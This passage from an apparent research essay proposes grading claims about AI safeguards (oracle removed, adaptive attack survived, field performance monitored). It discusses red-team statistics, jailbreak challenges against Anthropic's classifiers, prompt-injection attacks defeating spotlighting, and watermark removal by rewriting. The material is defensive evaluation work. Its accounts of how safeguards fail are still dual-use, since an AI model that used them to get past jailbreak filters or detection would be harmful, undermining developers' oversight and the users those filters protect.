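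Explaining the cause of a failure does not show that a fix works, although a defence aimed at the cause seems more trustworthy than one that merely passed a test. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that an explanation of a model's internals should not decide whether people may use it. They cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal state and how well the model's answers reflected them, so knowing where the information was did not fix the answers. Circuit breakers were also based on a plausible account of how harmful answers arise inside a model, yet adaptive attackers still broke the defence.

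Konrad and colleagues compare AI systems with surgeons. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes and a procedure for withdrawing licences. The paper accepts that inspecting internals may be the most direct way to catch a model with hidden aims, but treats it as one source of evidence among several. That seems right, and it also applies to more modest claims. A team that finds an internal signal of harm still has to show that a product can use it.

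### Oracle removed

At this grade, the developer tests the complete defence under conditions that a product could meet, fixing every threshold beforehand and running the same inputs with and without the defence. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), of FAR.AI, argue for this comparison in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. If a guarded model gives no dangerous help, the safeguard may be working, or the model may not know enough to be dangerous. If the safeguard is working, there is reason to protect it. If the model lacks the knowledge, the safeguard is untested and could fail with a more capable model.

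The two measurements also lead to different decisions. A model with dangerous abilities and reliable refusals may be safe to offer through a company's own servers but not as an open-weight download. If a model has neither the abilities nor the refusals, it may be safe to release, though the company should improve its safeguards before building a more capable model. Bowen and colleagues add that testing a model with its safeguards in place gives only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because nobody can try every jailbreak.

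Outsiders find it hard to compare a model with and without its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) reports tests of four models from 2024 on chemistry questions and on realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 did about equally well on the questions, at 70–75%, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The team had no access to the models without their safeguards, so it substituted questions harmless enough to get past them, whereas a company could test its own models both ways.

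A claimed fix also has to be tested on inputs that are actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests that supposedly violated AI companies' usage policies. Some asked for advice on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A defence that blocks all ten would get a perfect score, partly for refusing acceptable requests.

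A detector's false alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. In a million inputs, it would flag 99 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 harmless inputs, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. A developer should therefore report both error rates and the share of flags that are correct at a realistic rate of attacks.

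### A detector that can answer "inconclusive"

Delbianco and colleagues propose a certificate for text watermarks that states the conditions under which a detector's error rates hold. The provider would list the model and detector versions, the languages and lengths tested, how predictable the text was, the amount of editing, the error rates, and when it will test again. The detector would then return one of three verdicts: watermark supported, not supported, or inconclusive.

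To set this up, the provider collects marked and unmarked texts of the same kind as the one in question and scores them all. For each label y (marked or unmarked), it computes

p_y = (1 + number of texts with label y that fit the label no better than the new text) / (1 + number of texts with label y).

The higher a text scores, the better it fits the label "marked" and the worse it fits "unmarked". The detector rules out a label if that label's p-value is at or below a chosen limit. In their simulations, Delbianco and colleagues used 1% for "unmarked" and 10% for "marked", because wrongly attributing a text to a provider usually does more harm than missing a watermark. The watermark is supported if only "marked" remains and not supported if only "unmarked" remains, while the result is inconclusive if both or neither remain. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number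 of comparison texts, so the provider needs at least 99 unmarked texts before the detector can rule out "unmarked" at the 1% limit.

In the simulation, when an editor had replaced 10% of the tokens, the detector found evidence for the watermark in 24% of marked texts at 200 tokens and in 90% at 3,200. Results were inconclusive for about two thirds of the shorter texts. Reporting an inconclusive result is much more useful than forcing a yes or no, because readers can see that most short texts do not contain enough evidence.

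The error limits hold only if the new text resembles the comparison texts, including in how heavily it was edited. A person checking a suspicious essay doesn't know how much editing it has had, so choosing the right comparison set is close to an oracle condition. The provider could instead use a mixture of lightly and heavily edited texts, but the detector would then probably return "inconclusive" more often.

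### Adaptive attack survived

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known guidelines for testing a defence against adaptive attackers. They require a precise threat model because, without one, either no experiment could contradict a robustness claim or any experiment could. They also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Keeping a filter's design private may therefore slow attackers down, but a developer can't rely on it when claiming robustness.

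Carlini and colleagues consider tests with attacks that do not adapt to the defense "of very limited utility". In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner included an attacker who was unaware of the detector, to show that some detectors failed even then. By 2019 they regretted not explaining this purpose and discouraged others from citing the study to support such tests.

The guidelines include a long checklist, which asks evaluators to confirm, for example, that the attack works on the undefended model and that doubling the number of attack steps does not make it more successful. But Carlini and colleagues warn that the items are neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could pass them all, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not pass them all. Evaluation is therefore hard to reduce to a checklist, and much depends on who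 does it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends separating the red team, the people who attack the system, from those who build the defence, so that they do not share blind spots. It also recommends giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defence or looser thresholds, because a real attacker might put in much more effort.

Researchers who attack a defence have obligations too. If a defence claims to resist only small changes to an image, a large change that fools it is worth publishing but doesn't refute the claim. An attack that fails also needs checking, and Carlini and colleagues suggest trying any new attack on defences that others have already broken.

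*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a calculation to show why that check matters. Suppose an attack team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one (0.9/0.1 = 9). But if it also breaks 85% of acceptable systems, the ratio is only 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, and a failed attack is weak evidence that a new system is acceptable. The success rate against unsafe systems is 90% in both cases, so that figure alone doesn't show how strong the evidence from a failed attack is.

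### How much can a clean result prove?

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

An evaluator who sees no successes in n attempts can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983, and applies it to a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. Even if a model answers none of them harmfully, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 0.57%.

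A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If a tester makes 1,000 attempts without success, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, and an attacker who also makes 1,000 attempts would then have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this attacker's chance is below 5%, the tester would need about 58,000 attempts without a success, or 58 for each one the attacker can make.

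The calculation also assumes independent attempts, but benchmark prompts often come in families of near-copies. If m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family, a standard approximation is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give as much information as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

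Attempts by a human attacker are even less independent, because each one builds on the last. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. In the public challenge to Anthropic's classifiers, the independent units are closer to the 339 participants than to the more than 300,000 exchanges. Four of the participants answered all eight questions, a success rate of 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 3%. Counting by exchange would give about one in 75,000. A thousand similar people might produce a dozen complete jailbreaks, and anyone who found one could share it.

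All these limits apply only to attempts like those in the test. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real users' queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is unsurprising, since most users aren't attackers. It would be more important to compare the test prompts with those that real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. A model could therefore show no failures on a benchmark and still have a high rate of harm in use, if the benchmark lacks the prompts that cause the harm.

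Random tests are poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in a billion cases. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and may go almost directly to the fault, which is the main reason a larger benchmark cannot replace an adaptive attack.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the system equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. A clean result would have to shift the odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "acceptable" means half that, this takes 915 independent prompts, rising to about 92,000 if "unsafe" means 0.01%. For rare but catastrophic harms, the evidence will have to come largely from skilled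 attackers and from limits on access.

### Field performance monitored

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers the step from testing to continued use. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. It also recommends that third parties gather some of the evidence or check it. The reassessment plan matters most for this grade, since a new jailbreak can make a safeguard inadequate without any change to the product.

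A developer can present all this as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice with less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each member gets and how long it takes. To account for the delay that bans cause, the developer tells members when they would have lost an account and adds the time a separate team needed to open a new one.

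The developer then estimates how the chance of causing harm rises with the time a novice invests, and how much time novices are willing to invest. Time spent evading safeguards leaves less for everything else, so the safeguards lower the estimated risk. If new jailbreaks push the forecast risk towards a preset limit, the developer must fix the safeguards or restrict access before the risk reaches that limit. Clymer and colleagues assume this response takes a month but call that figure arbitrary.

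This approach relies on delays long enough to deter attackers, such as weeks of work, which might exceed what a novice will invest. It can therefore be consistent with the warning from Athalye and colleagues that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust, since a few more seconds of computing deter nobody. The delay counts only if each attacker has to face it, so the developer also needs to watch for shared jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues would do this by offering rewards and monitoring black markets.

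Critics can challenge specific claims in the argument, such as the claim that the red team is more capable than the novices it stands in for. If that is false, the risk estimate is no longer supported. The weakest part of the argument is probably its model of human behaviour, which relies on expert surveys. Google DeepMind acknowledges the same difficulty in its paper. Red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but relating that to overall risk needs more research.

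In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise such safety cases from a safety engineering perspective. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced hazards throughout design and production, and a successful test flight is only one part of the argument. AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished. Feakins and colleagues want them to also cover the choice of training data and methods, and to continue until the developer retires the system. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also discuss AI safety researcher Greenblatt's view that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

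The continuing tests in Clymer and colleagues' example answer part of this criticism, but the example barely covers how the developer trained the model. The risk of paper safety also grows as more depends on the documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, note that emerging laws increasingly treat such frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. A company would find it harder to write a document that merely confirms its own view that a system is safe if it had to name in advance the results that would make it withdraw the system.

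Konrad and colleagues propose authorising a model for a specific use, and only if the deployment meets six conditions: a defined scope, outputs that someone can check, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and predefined triggers for withdrawal. A deployment that fails any one condition would not be authorised, however well it meets the others.

This rule is strict. Konrad and colleagues rate existing safeguards in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and give each field a low rating on at least one condition. Medicine is rated low on monitoring. A review found a planned follow-up study in the documents of only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US drug regulator. If a low rating counted as a missing condition, the rule would block any deployment in these fields that did no more than current practice requires. That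 strictness is defensible for a system that recommends prison sentences, but probably excessive for a spam filter. The grade should always require monitoring and triggers for withdrawal, and the other conditions should depend on whom a failure would hurt.

### Three claims under the standard

Delbianco and colleagues' three verdicts also suit claims about defences, since many tests are too weak to confirm or refute such claims. The table applies the verdicts to three possible claims about defences from the earlier sections. It leaves out the mechanism because the developers know what each defence does.

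| Claim | Oracle removed | Adaptive attack survived | Field performance monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting stops prompt injection | Supported only as a small reduction in fixed attacks | Not supported: the search attack succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini | Inconclusive: no field data |
| OpenAI's watermark identifies ChatGPT's text | Supported for most long, unedited prose | Not supported: rewriting removes the mark | Inconclusive: no detection rates from real use |
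| Anthropic's classifiers prevent universal jailbreaks | Supported against prepared attacks, with few refusals | Not supported for the version the UK institute broke, inconclusive for the newest | Inconclusive to outsiders: Anthropic publishes few results |

A developer could say that spotlighting, the prompt-based defence, slightly reduced the success of known attacks on some models. They might use it despite this small benefit, because it needs no oracle and hardly affects the agent's ordinary work. But the adaptive results rule out relying on it for an agent that can send money.

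OpenAI can cite its watermark's 80% detection rate for unedited 200-token passages on psychology, but not for edited text, where detection falls steeply. In practice, people often edit the text. OpenAI needs evidence that the watermark survives deliberate removal only if it claims that it does.

The classifiers have the strongest evidence. Anthropic reports that its newest published design flagged 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial, and that people in its bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours, which doesn't prove that none exists. To publicly meet the highest grade, Anthropic would have to report how often jailbreaks appear in the product and how long they last. Outsiders could then compare the report with Anthropic's own forecast of how often highly effective jailbreaks would be public.

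### How far does the comparison with clinical trials go?

New drugs go through a similar sequence. After laboratory work, phase 1 trials check safety and dosage in a small group, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with existing treatment in many more patients. Phase 4 studies follow patients after approval. A laboratory can publish early results on a promising molecule, but a company can't sell it as a cure on the basis of those results.

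AI developers could adopt several habits from medicine. Kaur recalls that regulators once accepted the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Disasters such as thalidomide led to today's requirement for trials large enough to detect harm, with plans registered in advance. Medical researchers also distrust substitute measures, such as a blood test, unless they predict what happens to patients. An AI model's refusal rate is one such substitute. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that when jailbreak papers give one method hundreds of tries and its rival only one, the comparison is as unsound as comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

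The comparison with medicine fails where attackers adapt deliberately. A tumour can become resistant to a drug, but an attacker can read about a defence on the day of publication, design a way around it and give the method to thousands of others. Bacteria don't plan, but antibiotics are still the closest medical parallel, because resistance spreads and doctors have to keep checking whether a drug still works.

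Attackers adapt, so a test of a defence can't be interpreted in the same way as a drug trial. A phase 3 result can guide doctors for years, but an adaptive test can go out of date in a week even if the defence hasn't changed, so its result should carry a date. Trial organisers can also recruit patients like those who will take the drug, whereas nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers. And while a drug that works for 90% of patients helps them whatever happens to the rest, a defence that stops 90% of attackers may soon stop almost nobody if the others publish their method.

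### Would a high bar stifle early research?

Many useful ideas start as small experiments under ideal conditions. If every paper had to show field performance, only large companies could publish on defences.

But the standard applies to what researchers claim, and they can publish with any grade of evidence. Papernot and colleagues could have released the same distillation results in 2015 with an abstract saying the method stopped one existing attack on two small networks. Carlini and colleagues also list reasons to study robustness that are unrelated to attackers, such as measuring how far machine vision falls short of human vision. A paper with that purpose doesn't need to make a security claim.

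Early work is still at some risk, because reviewers might treat a low grade as a reason to reject a paper, which would encourage authors to overstate their results. Conferences could reduce this risk by asking authors to state the grade in the abstract and telling reviewers to judge whether the evidence matches it. Releasing the code and the trained model would also help, because a better-funded group could then run the adaptive attack that the authors couldn't afford.

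The same approach works for a company that needs a safeguard before the tests are complete. If the alternative is no safeguard, the company can deploy one that no adaptive attacker has tried to break, as long as it discloses that.
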